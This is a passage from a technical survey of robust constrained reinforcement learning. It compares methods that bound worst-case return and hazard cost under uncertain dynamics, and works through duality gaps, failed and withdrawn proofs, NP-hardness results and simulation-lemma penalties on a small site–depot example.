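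The list also has gaps inside the training range. A simulator with a pole mass of 0.35 isn't on it, and its next state is generally not a mixture of the next states from the three that are. The critics also have to estimate values for states that only the perturbed simulators reach. The agent never acts from those states unless the unperturbed simulator happens to lead there, so the estimates may be poor for the states that the worst case depends on.

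### The robust primal–dual method

Wang and colleagues raise the same objection to R3C as to RCPG: its ordinary policy gradient ignores how the worst kernel moves with the policy. Their robust primal–dual method uses the gradient of the worst-case values themselves. It writes the constraint as a floor on a utility, as with the safety return, so both worst cases are minima, and the objective is

V_r + λ(V_u − b),

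where V_u is the worst-case utility and b is its floor. Without model uncertainty, the sum of two value functions is the value function of the summed reward, and one critic could learn it. Here the two minima may come from different kernels, so the method has to estimate them separately and add them afterwards.

The minimum over states in δ-contamination has no gradient where two states tie, so Wang and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation that never exceeds the true minimum. Smoothing therefore loosens the bounds a little, but they remain valid if the value estimates are exact.

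The method also caps λ at 2/(ζ(1 − γ)), where ζ is the margin by which some policy meets the constraint in the worst case. In the chain, always leaving has a worst-case cost of 1.778, so ζ is 0.122 and the cap is about 33. If λ ends strictly below the cap, the returned policy meets the worst-case constraint to within 2ε, after a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε⁴. (The policy may still be only a stationary point, with better policies elsewhere.)

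Wang and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated decision processes, an 8-by-8 frozen lake with holes, and a taxi task, with δ at 0.2 and 0.3. They compared it with a non-robust method and a "heuristic" method that uses the same robust critics with an ordinary gradient. In their plots, both robust methods met the worst-case constraint, the non-robust method did not, and the full method achieved a higher return than the heuristic one. The full and heuristic methods both give return and utility separate worst cases, so comparing them isolates the effect of the gradient.

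These tasks provide little evidence about conflict between the bounds. In the frozen lake, falling into a hole yields neither reward nor utility and reaching the end yields both, so slipping into a hole is likely to be bad for both. In the taxi task, the utilities are random numbers.

### Training two sets of dynamics

Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, train separate dynamics models for return and utility. Their method, RCPO, begins each policy update with two gradient-descent searches, one for the transition kernel with the lowest return and one for the kernel with the lowest utility. After every gradient step, it projects the kernel back into the uncertainty set around the fitted model. For large problems, the kernels are parametrised functions, such as mixtures of Gaussians.

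The policy update has two stages and no λ. RCPO first improves return under return's kernel, within a limited distance of the current policy. It then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint under the utility's kernel. Each stage needs trajectories from its own kernel, so this design duplicates rollouts as well as critics. (The printed constraint for the projection omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) that an earlier formula in the paper includes. At γ = 0.9, the omission would understate a predicted loss of utility tenfold.)

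Sun and colleagues bound how far each update can fall short of the constraint. The bound is very loose. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and a limit of 0.001 on the divergence between successive policies, it permits a shortfall of about 95 or more, on a utility scale that runs to 10. The bound also holds only if each search ends within ε of the true worst case. An unfinished search overstates the utility, so a developer can't use its result as a guarantee.

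In the experiments, RCPO did better than its theorem guarantees. The small tasks use uncertainty sets with a KL-divergence radius of 0.1 or 0.15, with five runs each. Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with PCPO, which is constrained but not robust, and with robust value iteration, which is unconstrained. Only RCPO met the constraint in a gambling problem with a utility floor of 2.5 and in a 4-by-4 frozen lake with a floor of 0.7. Its reward in the gambling problem was still close to that of robust value iteration. In a chain of 40 nodes with a floor of 6, all three methods met the constraint.

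The largest task, Point Gather, rewards a simulated robot for collecting green apples and limits how much red fruit it takes. With Gaussian noise added to the environment, RCPO met its threshold of 0.1 and earned much more reward than the non-robust methods PCPO and CPO. Sun and colleagues report no ablation. Nobody ran RCPO, R3C or the primal–dual method with one kernel for both signals, so the case for separate kernels rests more on mathematics than on measurements.

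### Deep methods since 2025

Researchers have recently looked mostly for substitutes that need less computation than the two searches. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) replace each search with a correction, a single number added to the expected value. For a critic that is linear in its features, the worst next state within a certain kind of set changes the expected value by the set's radius times the size of the critic's weights. Return and cost each have their own critic, radius and correction, and there is no adversary to train.

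The formula is exact only for linear critics, but the experiments use networks with two hidden layers. The constraint also limits the highest cost at any moment rather than J_c. On a cart and pole with perturbed gravity, the robust policy had a peak cost of zero, while a standard Lagrangian method exceeded the limit. On a simulated running robot, the robust policy stayed under its limit of 0.1 and had the highest return. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained only the robust method with perturbed gravity, so the benefit could come from that training rather than from the corrections.

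*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) introduces a milder alternative called RAMU. RAMU puts a probability distribution over transition models and gives the bad ones extra weight, separately in the return and cost targets. It needs no adversarial search, but it doesn't in general bound the result under the single worst model.

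*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) includes RAMU in its benchmark, along with SPiDR, which penalises cost where models disagree. In one task, a robot arm has to open a drawer under conditions outside its training range. SPiDR succeeded in 99.6% of episodes and stayed within the cost budget in 84%. A method that randomised the dynamics during training opened the drawer equally well but never stayed within the budget. This comparison overstates the benefit of robustness, because the second method had no cost constraint.

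The choice is still unsettled, and two other papers differ on it. *TCRL* (2026) trains a separate network for worst-case cost, though its adversary corrupts the agent's observations rather than the dynamics. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) uses a single adversary to degrade both return and safety.

### Are two worst cases too cautious?

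The two bounds can be impossible to reach in the same model. For the quarter-leaving policy, the bounds are a return of 1.829 and a cost of 1.939. But return equals cost in the chain for every u, so it seems wasteful to prepare for both at once.

But the developer has promised both a minimum return and a maximum cost, and both promises must hold whatever the true value of u is. A minimum return above 1.829 would be false if u is 0.25, and a maximum cost below 1.939 would be false if u is 0.75. The developer can't tighten either bound without evidence that rules out some value of u.

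The same goes for the return that the robot gives up. The policy that stays within budget for every u guarantees a return of only 1.727. If u is in fact 0.25, its cost is also 1.727, and 0.173 of the budget goes unused. A developer who knew that u was 0.25 could have earned 1.9. The loss comes from not knowing u, and any fixed policy that must be safe for every u pays it. (A policy that estimated u as it went along might recover some of it.)

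Real excess caution often has another source, the rectangular uncertainty set, which lets the worst case pick a new simulator at every step. On a walker task with uncertain thigh length, Mankowitz and colleagues found that R3C kept its cost well below the threshold even in the test environments, and they suggest that the robust variants may be overly conservative. Their worst case includes a walker whose thigh is 0.225 long at one step and 0.17 at the next, and it would still do so with a single critic.

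The objection does succeed when the developer cares about one combined number. Suppose each unit of cost has a fixed price λ, as when an operator simply pays for damage, and there is no separate budget. The quantity to guarantee is then J_r − λJ_c, and only one world will determine it. The paired bounds still give a valid floor for it but, as the inequality for the single adversary showed, one that can be too low. The shortfall is at most the smaller of two amounts:

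- λ times the difference between the highest cost and the cost under return's worst kernel;
- the difference between the return under cost's worst kernel and the lowest return.

A developer can compute both by evaluating the policy once more under each kernel, with the other signal.

The shortfall can change which policy looks best. At λ = 1.1, a robot that never leaves the site has a return and a cost of 2, so its net result is −0.2 for every u. A robot that always leaves does better, with a net result of −0.178 at worst. But its paired score is −0.501, because that score combines its lowest return, 1.455, with its highest cost, 1.778. Training on the paired score would therefore favour the robot that never leaves, which has both the worse guarantee and the higher cost. When the weight λ on cost is fixed and there is no budget, a single adversary that minimises the weighted sum works better.

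## Trading return against cost when each has its own worst case

When the developer has a cost budget but no fixed weight for hazard, λ is only a search tool. The developer adjusts it to find the policy with the highest worst-case return among those whose worst-case cost stays within budget. This search works with one known model, but when return and cost each have their own worst-case kernel, it can miss the best policy at every value of λ. Several methods avoid the multiplier for this reason, but one team has withdrawn its method's main guarantee and another has weakened its own.

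### Why the multiplier works with one known model

The occupancy of a state and action is the expected discounted number of times a policy takes that action in that state. Return is the sum of occupancy times reward, and cost is the sum of occupancy times hazard cost. When the kernel is known, both sums use the same occupancies, so J_r − λJ_c is the sum of occupancy times the single reward r − λc.

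The proof also relies on the fact that, under a known kernel, any weighted average of two policies' occupancies is the occupancy of some third policy. In the site–depot chain with u known to be 0.5, a robot that never leaves spends 2 discounted steps at the site, and one that always leaves spends 1.6. A robot that leaves 44.4% of the time spends 1.8, halfway between the two.

*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) outlines the usual argument from there. The score is linear in the occupancies, so by a minimax theorem the value is the same whether the policy or λ is chosen first. As with the single adversary, choosing the policy first gives the constrained problem itself, while training algorithms rely on the other order. The value with λ first is never lower, and the difference between the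 two values, the duality gap, is zero under strong duality. Ganguly and colleagues note that Slater's condition is enough for strong duality when the model is known.

With u = 0.5 and d = 1.9, the best return within budget is 1.9, and the policy that achieves it leaves 21.1% of the time. Every policy scores 1.9 at λ = 1, so this policy ties for the best score, but the multiplier doesn't distinguish it from the others.

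### The step that fails with two kernels

With separate worst cases, the return comes from occupancies under one transition kernel and the cost from occupancies under another, so there is no longer a single set of occupancies to multiply by r − λc.

Averaging occupancies fails as well. Each kernel has a policy that matches the average, but that policy depends on u, and the robot has to commit to one policy before anyone knows u. For a mixture with 55% weight on never leaving and 45% on always leaving, the matching policy leaves 37.3% of the time if u is 0.25 and 42.1% of the time if u is 0.75.

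Ma and colleagues credit Ghosh (2024) with pointing out that the standard proof fails at this step. That left open whether strong duality itself can fail, and their two-state example shows that it can.

### The duality gap on the site–depot chain

Let ℓ be the probability that the policy chooses "leave" at the site. The worst-case return occurs at u = 0.25 and the worst-case cost at u = 0.75:

worst-case return = 1/(0.5 + 0.1875ℓ)

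worst-case cost = 1/(0.5 + 0.0625ℓ).

For a budget of 1.9, the best robust policy is the one found earlier, which leaves 42.1% of the time and guarantees a return of 1.727.

If λ is chosen first, the policy maximises the worst-case return minus λ times the amount by which the worst-case cost exceeds 1.9. As ℓ rises, this score falls, rises, or falls and then rises, depending on λ, so its maximum is always at one end. Never leaving scores 2 − 0.1λ, and always leaving scores 1.455 + 0.122λ. Both score 1.755 at λ = 2.455, and at any other λ one of them scores more than that. The value with λ first is therefore 1.755, and the duality gap is 0.027.

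| Policy | Worst-case return | Worst-case cost | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 2.455 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves | 2.000 | 2.000 | 1.800 | 1.755 | 1.700 |
| Leaves 42.1% of the time | 1.727 | 1.900 | 1.727 | 1.727 | 1.727 |
| Always leaves | 1.455 | 1.778 | 1.699 | 1.755 | 1.821 |

The middle policy uses exactly its budget, so its score is 1.727 for every λ. One of the other two policies always scores strictly higher, so an exact solver will never select the middle one.

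The harm is greater than the small gap of 0.027 suggests. One of the solver's two candidate policies is over budget for every u, and the other guarantees 16% less return than the best robust policy.

We can also see the gap by plotting worst-case return against worst-case cost. A policy with worst-case cost z has worst-case return z/(3 − z). This curve runs from z = 1.778 to z = 2 and lies below the straight line between its ends. Using the multiplier, we can find only the ends, so we get the value on the line (1.755) for a budget of 1.9 instead of the value on the curve (1.727). The gap is zero at both ends and widest near 1.894, so a budget of 1.9 gives close to the largest gap for this chain.

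(Ma and colleagues print a different figure, a gap of 21/22 at a constraint threshold of 1. No policy can meet that threshold, which corresponds to a cost budget of 1. The largest worst-case constraint value any policy reaches is 2/9, and the printed formula would need the robot to choose "leave" with probability 8. The sign is also impossible, since they subtract the value with λ first from the value with the policy first. Their theorem survives, because the same formulas give a genuine gap at every threshold strictly between 0 and 2/9.)

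With the hazard at the depot, the gap disappears because both worst cases occur at u = 0.25. The robust problem is then an ordinary constrained problem, and the usual proof applies.

### One coin toss per run

Ma and colleagues also describe how Zhang and colleagues (2024) restore strong duality by having the agent draw one deterministic policy at random at the start of each run and follow it until the end. In the chain, the robot would draw "never leave" with probability 0.55 and "always leave" with probability 0.45. The expected return is then at least 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.455 = 1.755, and the expected cost is at most 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1.778 = 1.9. The mixture meets the budget and closes the duality gap by raising the return the robot can guarantee.

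The drawback is that the budget holds only on average over coin tosses. In the 55% of runs where the robot stays at the site throughout, it is certain to incur a cost of 2. An operator with a large fleet may accept that, but one with a single machine probably won't. Ma and colleagues object that the change redefines the problem, which usually requires a policy that makes a new choice at each step.

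Multiplier training can produce the same mixture by accident. Suppose the policy improves by small steps and λ changes much more slowly. While the robot never leaves, its cost is over budget, so λ rises. Leaving slightly more often doesn't improve the score until λ reaches 3, and the policy then switches to always leaving. This puts the cost under budget, so λ falls, but the policy doesn't switch back until λ drops below 2.01. Apart from the short transitions, the algorithm spends 55% of its updates on one policy and 45% on the other. The average worst-case cost over training is 1.9, but the last saved policy has a worst-case cost of either 2 or 1.778.

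Ma and colleagues caution that a multiplier algorithm can still converge to the best policy despite a duality gap. In the chain, the algorithm does not converge to the best robust policy, because that policy is at a minimum of the score and small steps lead away from it.

### Gradients that cancel

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues show that finding the best policy for a fixed λ can fail too, even when λ is right. Their example has two possible kernels, P₁ and P₂, and two actions. They also treat the main objective as a cost, so the algorithm minimises the objective plus λ times the constraint cost. One policy always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. For both policies, P₁ is the worst kernel for the objective and P₂ is the worst for the constraint.

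If the second policy is changed to take the first action more often, the objective improves under P₁ but the constraint cost rises under P₂. At λ = 1 these effects cancel exactly in every state, so gradient steps leave the policy unchanged, even though switching to the first action everywhere would lower the total. A small change to the example makes the second policy strictly better than all its neighbours, and gradient steps from nearby policies then lead to it.

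Their theorem shows that for every discount factor γ, there is a problem with two kernels in which, at the optimal λ, the sum of the two gradients offers no improvement at a policy that is worse than the best one by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9, this bound is about 1.69 on a scale that runs to 10. This can't happen with one known kernel if the starting distribution gives every state some probability, because the sum is then the gradient of a single return, and any policy at which it offers no improvement is optimal.

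A gradient method can get stuck in the same way on the chain. At λ = 2.9, always leaving scores 1.81, compared with 1.71 for never leaving. But a robot that never leaves would lower its score by starting to leave occasionally, so a gradient method that starts with that policy keeps it.

### Following one gradient at a time

If adding the gradients causes the trouble, an algorithm can instead follow just one of them at each step. Three methods do this by computing the worst-case return and the worst-case cost separately, then improving whichever needs it more.

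The epigraph form, from the 2024 paper by Kitamura and colleagues, turns the return into a second constraint. The algorithm sets a target return y and looks for a policy that minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

max(y − worst-case return, worst-case cost − d).

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy meets both requirements and the algorithm raises y. Otherwise it lowers y. Each test halves the remaining range. In the chain, the algorithm tests the targets 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.625, 1.6875, 1.719 and 1.734, and all but 1.75 and 1.734 can be met. After these seven rounds, the best guaranteed return must lie between 1.719 and 1.734, and the true value is 1.727. The return shortfall grows with ℓ and the cost shortfall shrinks, so their maximum has a single lowest point, which gradient steps find.

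RRPO, the method of Ma and colleagues, dispenses with the outer search. At each iteration it checks the current policy. If a constraint fails by more than a tolerance, the next step improves that constraint. If the constraints hold but the return is below the best recorded so far, the next step improves the return. If the policy passes every check, the algorithm records it and raises the return threshold to match. (As printed, this last case changes only the record and the threshold, so the same policy passes again at the next iteration. An implementation also needs to improve the return there.)

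The third method is RNPG, by Ganguly and colleagues. It minimises a single maximum with a fixed scale w. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the main objective can be the amount by which the return falls short of 1/(1 − γ), and RNPG minimises

max(return shortfall/w, worst-case cost − d).

With a large w, the first term is small, so reducing even a slight violation of the budget takes priority, though the solution can still be a little over budget. In the chain with w = 50, the exact minimum is a policy that leaves 39.8% of the time, with a worst-case cost of 1.905 and a worst-case return of 1.740. The general bound on the excess is 2/(w(1 − γ)), or 0.08 here. At γ = 0.99 and the same w, the bound is 4, so a developer who changes the horizon needs to recheck w. A developer can also subtract a safety margin from d during training.

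### What the experiments found

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tested their epigraph algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, on randomly generated problems with five constraints, using ten seeds. They used three settings: five possible kernels, a rectangular set defined by KL divergence, and a single known kernel. In every setting, EpiRC-PGS quickly found a policy that stayed within all its budgets and had a low objective cost. The plain multiplier method failed to find such a policy in the KL setting, and averaging its policies over training failed with five kernels. Averaging the occupancies came close to the optimum with one known kernel, but this can't be done with several kernels because there is no common occupancy to average.

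Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG with EpiRC-PGS on four tasks. EpiRC-PGS ran ten rounds of its outer search, with 100 policy updates in each. The table gives run times in seconds. The paper lists only one time per task for RNPG, without a discount factor.

| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.99 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
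| Random problem, 15 states | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

River swim is the closest of these to the site–depot chain. A swimmer moves along six islands, with rewards at both banks and a hazard cost that rises towards the far one. RNPG was the only method to find a policy within budget in this problem. On the random problem, it met the constraint and earned more reward than EpiRC-PGS.

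One variant minimises the same maximum as RNPG but takes plain projected gradient steps, as EpiRC-PGS does, instead of limiting the KL divergence between successive policies. It was also faster than EpiRC-PGS, so much of RNPG's speedup comes from dropping the outer search. But it still sometimes exceeded the cost budget in river swim, so minimising a single maximum doesn't alone explain RNPG's safety.

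According to Ganguly and colleagues, another weakness of the outer search is that it needs accurate evaluations. In the chain, if noise made the target 1.719 look unreachable, the search would discard every higher target and could never return to 1.727. In a cart-and-pole task with neural networks, their version of the single maximum was the only method that stayed within budget.

Ma and colleagues report RRPO's results beyond the gridworld mostly as plots. When they raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003 in a task where a car has to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO incurred much less cost than the non-robust method. On a simulated running robot with an energy constraint, a robust method that ignored the constraint scored highest but violated it. RRPO satisfied the constraint and did better than a robust multiplier method. They also compared RRPO with a robust version of CRPO,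 the algorithm RRPO builds on. CRPO outputs a random choice from the policies it visited, while RRPO outputs the best policy it recorded, and CRPO's return varied much more between runs.

### The withdrawn guarantee

The epigraph paper originally claimed to be the first to guarantee finding a near-optimal policy, after a number of evaluations that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε. The claim depended on a theorem that the maximum of the shortfalls has no false minima, meaning policies where gradient steps stop even though a better policy exists. An erratum on the first page reports an error in the proof and withdraws the main result.

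The error concerns ties, where several combinations of signal and kernel are equally bad and the algorithm can follow the gradient of any of them. The proof showed that none of these gradients is zero unless the policy is optimal, then wrongly assumed the same of their averages. Gradients of +1 and −1, for example, average to zero. The cancellation that the epigraph form was meant to avoid can therefore return wherever shortfalls tie. The outer search moves towards such ties because, if the budget binds, both shortfalls are zero at the best policy when y is correct.

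*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample to the theorem itself. It has three states, one of them costly, two actions and two kernels, with γ = 0.9. Under one kernel, the second action is dangerous in the first non-costly state and safe in the second. Under the other kernel, this is reversed. Always taking the second action has a worst-case cost of 0.505, while always taking the first has a worst-case cost of 0.1. Starting from the second action, a small shift towards the first in either state lowers the cost under one kernel but raises it by more under the other. The worst-case cost therefore rises in every direction, and gradient steps of size η stay within 3η of the worse policy.

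This example has only one cost signal, and its uncertainty set isn't rectangular. It shows that a particular algorithm can fail, which would matter less if another could succeed.

### Hardness with many constraints

The 2026 paper also proves that, with rectangular transitions and several budgets, even deciding whether any policy satisfies all the budgets is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in general unless P = NP. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a robust constrained problem. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause.

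In the translation, nature first sends the agent to one of the clauses. The agent picks one of the clause's three conditions and moves to the state for the variable in that condition. There its policy chooses true or false, and the agent stays in that state from then on. All clauses that mention the variable share this state, so the agent can't set the variable to true for one clause and false for another.

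Each clause has its own hazard cost. At γ = 0.9, this cost is 0.909 for the step at the clause. On each later step, it is 0.909 if the agent's setting satisfies the chosen condition and 1 if it doesn't. The cost at the clause step ensures that nature's worst choice for each cost signal is that signal's own clause. If the agent follows a satisfying assignment, every worst-case cost is 8.18. If no such assignment exists, every policy, including randomised ones, exceeds 8.18 by at least 0.37 on at least one signal. An efficient method for deciding whether a policy can meet a budget of 8.18 on all the signals would therefore solve 3-SAT.

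Slater's condition doesn't make the robust problem easy. If we raise each budget by 0.18, a satisfiable instance has a policy with slack on every constraint, while an unsatisfiable one still has no policy within budget.

A related proof covers a single cost signal and a finite list of complete transition kernels, with no rectangular structure. It shows that at γ = 0.9, even getting within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard, on a scale that runs to 10. A developer faces this version of the problem when they keep a long list of complete simulators and assume that one of them is right throughout a run.

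Both results concern the search for a good policy. Computing the worst-case return and worst-case cost of a given policy is still easy in these problems, so a developer can check any policy that an algorithm proposes. But the developer may not learn how much more return a better policy would have guaranteed, or whether a failed search means that no safe policy exists.

### What RRPO and RNPG still guarantee

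Kitamura and colleagues cite the RRPO paper, by Ma and colleagues, as an example of the setting they prove hard. The RRPO theorem doesn't contradict their hardness result, because Ma and colleagues had already corrected it. The first version bounded the error by a term that shrinks with training. After a public review discussion revealed a mistake, they added a term proportional to c, the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the set for any state and action. This term applies to both the loss of return and the permitted constraint violation, and more training doesn't reduce it.

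In the hard instances c is 1, its largest possible value, so the corrected theorem guarantees little there. If the original theorem were true, these instances could be solved efficiently, so some such restriction was unavoidable unless P = NP. In the site–depot chain c is 0.5. The constant multiplying c can also be large. One step of the proof multiplies the distance between two occupancy distributions by 2/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.005 makes this term 100, the whole range of returns. RRPO's guarantee is therefore informative mainly for very small uncertainty sets, where robustness matters least.

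RNPG has no such error term, but its guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The faster guarantee gives a policy within budget after a number of iterations that grows as 1/ε², but it requires the optimal policy's cost to be below the budget by a known margin. That excludes problems where the constraint lowers the optimal return, including the chain, where the best policy's cost equals the budget of 1.9. A slower guarantee drops this condition but allows a violation of up to ε and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations.

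Both versions also assume that one policy solves the problem from every starting state. Without constraints, such a policy exists when the sets are rectangular, but a budget can rule it out. In the chain with w = 50, the best policy for a robot that starts at the site leaves 39.8% of the time. A robot that starts at the depot can't incur a cost above 1, so the budget never binds and its best policy is to stay at the site after the first step.

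The remaining assumption is that every transition probability in the uncertainty set is less than 1/γ times its value in the central model. At γ = 0.5 a probability can almost double, and the chain satisfies the assumption. At γ = 0.99 a probability can rise by only about 1%, so a probability of 0.5 has to stay below 0.506. The set built earlier from 10,000 observations lets a probability move by 0.017, which is enough to break this limit. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce the assumption in their experiments.

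The hardness paper doesn't mention RNPG, and its result doesn't refute RNPG's theorems, which assume a central model close enough to every model nature can choose. In the hard instances, nature can send the agent to any clause with certainty, so no central model is close enough to them all. At γ = 0.9, two clauses are enough to violate the assumption. Ganguly and colleagues list relaxing their assumptions as future work, but the hardness result implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can have a comparable guarantee for all rectangular sets and any number of constraints.

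### One return and one budget

The proof for rectangular sets needs a separate cost signal for each clause, so the number of constraints grows with the size of the logic problem. A developer with one return and one hazard budget has only two signals. Kitamura and colleagues do not treat that case, and their proof does not show whether it is hard.

They do give two conditions under which false minima can't occur, provided the starting distribution covers every state. One is that each policy has a unique worst-case kernel. If the same kernel is always the only worst case for both return and cost, the maximum of the two shortfalls meets this condition, and following one gradient at a time is sound. The test for a shared kernel therefore also helps show when the policy search is reliable.

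When the two worst cases differ, a tie between the shortfalls involves two kernels, and this condition fails. The other condition requires a single worst-case model to give the highest cost for every action, which is unlikely when one model measures lost return and the other measures hazard. Neither condition is necessary, and in the chain the search succeeds without them. For a larger problem with one budget, a developer can start the search from several different policies and compare the guaranteed returns. Agreement between the runs is encouraging but doesn't prove that the result is optimal.

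## Keeping one accurate model and adding a penalty to each signal

The multiplier misses the best robust policy because return and cost come from different kernels. A developer can avoid this by keeping a single model, fitted by maximum likelihood, and lowering the reward and raising the hazard cost wherever that model may be wrong. The simulation lemma, a classical result, gives the size of both corrections.

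### The simulation lemma

Fix a policy, and let V(s) be its real value from state s. Imagine a run that follows the learned model q for its first k steps and the real dynamics p* afterwards. With k = 0 the run is entirely real, and as k grows it becomes entirely imagined. Raising k by one changes a single transition, since both runs share the imagined steps before it and continue in reality after it. The expected return therefore changes by the average of

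γ^(k+1) · (E_q[V(s′)] − E_p*[V(s′)])

over the states and actions that the model reaches at step k. Adding up these changes for all k gives the exact gap between the model's return and the real one.

Let w(s, a) be the total variation distance between the two next-state distributions, which is the probability that has to move to turn one into the other. The difference in expected V is at most w times the spread of V, meaning its highest value minus its lowest. So

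|J(q) − J(p*)| ≤ γ · Σ (model's discounted visits to s, a) · w(s, a) · (spread of V).

The proof works for any bounded signal, so it covers cost as well as return.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002) and also counts visits in the model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the reverse version, which counts visits in the real environment and takes V from the model. In both versions, one factor depends on the real dynamics. In the first, that factor is the spread of V, and often the only safe bound on it is V's full range, 1/(1 − γ) for signals between 0 and 1.

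That figure can be very loose. Suppose a machine earns 1 at every step in the model, but the real machine has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. At γ = 0.99, the model predicts a return of 100, and the real return is 50.3. With a spread of 100, the lemma bounds the gap at 99. With the real spread of 50.3, the bound is 49.7, which is exactly the actual gap. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the standard form is the best linear approximation for small errors, but becomes loose when the error or the discount factor is large.

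The error bound grows quadratically with the horizon because the horizon affects both the number of visits and the spread. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this growth as the reason some methods keep imagined rollouts below about ten steps.

### Two valid bounds from one model

Let β be γ times the spread of the return values, and κ be γ times the spread of the cost values. If the policy collects r − βw at each step in the model, its total is a lower bound on the real return. If it collects c + κw, its total is an upper bound on the real cost. Both bounds use the same rollouts and the same w. They need only a limit on the size of the model's error, whereas the variational corrections need the ratio p*/q.

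In the site–depot chain, suppose the fitted model has u = 0.5, which may be off by 0.25. For the robot that tries to leave a quarter of the time, the model predicts 1.882 for both return and cost. The robot spends 1.882 discounted steps at the site and tries to leave on 0.471 of them, and these attempts are the only uncertain transitions. The real value of the site is at most 2 and the depot is worth half as much, so the two values differ by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the correction is 0.5 × 0.471 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.059.

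| Method | Floor on return | Ceiling on cost | How often the robot must leave to pass a budget of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst cases | 1.829 | 1.939 | 42.1% |
| Penalties, spread of 1 | 1.824 | 1.941 | 44.4% |
| Penalties, spread of 2 (the whole range) | 1.765 | 2.000 | No policy passes |

With the right spread, the penalties come within 0.006 of the exact worst cases without any search over models. The lemma limits the error in either direction, so both bounds are valid even though the worst cases for return and cost occur at opposite values of u. If the hazard moves to the depot, the same model and correction give a cost ceiling of 0.176, compared with an exact worst case of 0.171.

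### Why return and cost need different scales

The chain uses β = κ only because its return and cost have the same spread. Suppose instead that γ = 0.99, returns range from 40 to 60 depending on the state, and the only hazard is a crash that costs 1 and ends the episode. The spread is 20 for return and at most 1 for cost, so β is 19.8 and κ is 0.99.

If w is 0.001 throughout a run of 100 discounted steps, the corrections are 1.98 for return and 0.099 for cost. Using the return scale for both would add 1.98 to a cost that can't exceed 1. Using the cost scale for both would subtract only 0.099 from the return, and the result might not be a lower bound.

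β and κ also depend on the units of their signals. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies β by ten and leaves κ unchanged. The average size of a signal has no effect, because adding a constant to every reward in an endless task raises all the values equally and their spread stays the same.

A more careful version would also let the uncertainty differ between the two signals. If a robot may land on either side of a corridor, and the two sides are equally safe but one is slower, only the reward needs a correction. A single w multiplied by two constants can't express this, so it gives looser bounds than necessary.

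### How the multiplier adds to the caution

With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the corrected signal at each step is

(r − βw) − λ(c + κw) = r − λc − (β + λκ)w.

Both corrections push the policy towards states and actions where the model is reliable. A larger λ only adds caution and leaves the transitions unchanged, whereas the single adversary could switch transition kernels as λ changed.

Keeping one set of transitions also removes the duality gap, because the corrected problem is an ordinary constrained problem in a known model. In the chain, the best policy for a budget of 1.9 leaves 44.4% of the time and guarantees a return of 1.700. Using exact worst cases would raise the guarantee to 1.727, so the developer gives up 0.027 of guaranteed return to get a problem that standard methods can solve.

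The danger is that raising λ also increases the penalty for uncertainty. In the chain, leaving is both the only way to reduce cost and the only uncertain action. Without corrections, leaving becomes worthwhile once λ passes 1. The corrections penalize each attempt to leave by 0.125 × (1 + λ), which raises that threshold to 3.

With the larger spread of 2, leaving never becomes worthwhile. The corrected cost is exactly 2 for every policy, so λ rises indefinitely, but the penalty for uncertainty rises as fast as the penalty for hazards. The robot therefore stays at the site permanently and has a real cost of 2, whereas always leaving would have a real cost of at most 1.778. Because the penalty is too large, training has led to the most dangerous policy available, although the cost ceiling of 2 is still valid.

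Realistic penalties can easily be this large. In the earlier example with 100 observations of each action, a transition probability could be off by 0.17. With γ = 0.99, using the whole range as the spread in the lemma adds about 17 to the cost of each step, although a step's hazard cost is at most 1.

### Adjusting the penalty to measured cost

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a cost version of the lemma, then warn that the resulting penalty can be so conservative that no policy satisfies the constraint. Their method, CAP, treats κ as a dial. After each real episode, it changes κ by

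α · (real cost − budget),

and sets it to zero if the result is negative. This has the same form as the usual update to λ, but it uses measured cost, so a model that understates cost can't mislead it. CAP leaves the reward uncorrected and therefore gives no floor on return.

In the chain, suppose the model keeps u, the chance that an attempt to leave fails, at 0.5. If u is really 0.75, κ settles at 0.475, the robot leaves 42.1% of the time, and its real cost equals the budget. If u is really 0.5, κ falls to zero because the model needs no correction. The adapted cost then fits the environment the robot has experienced, but it is no longer an upper bound over the whole uncertainty set. The robot may also have exceeded the budget while κ was adjusting.

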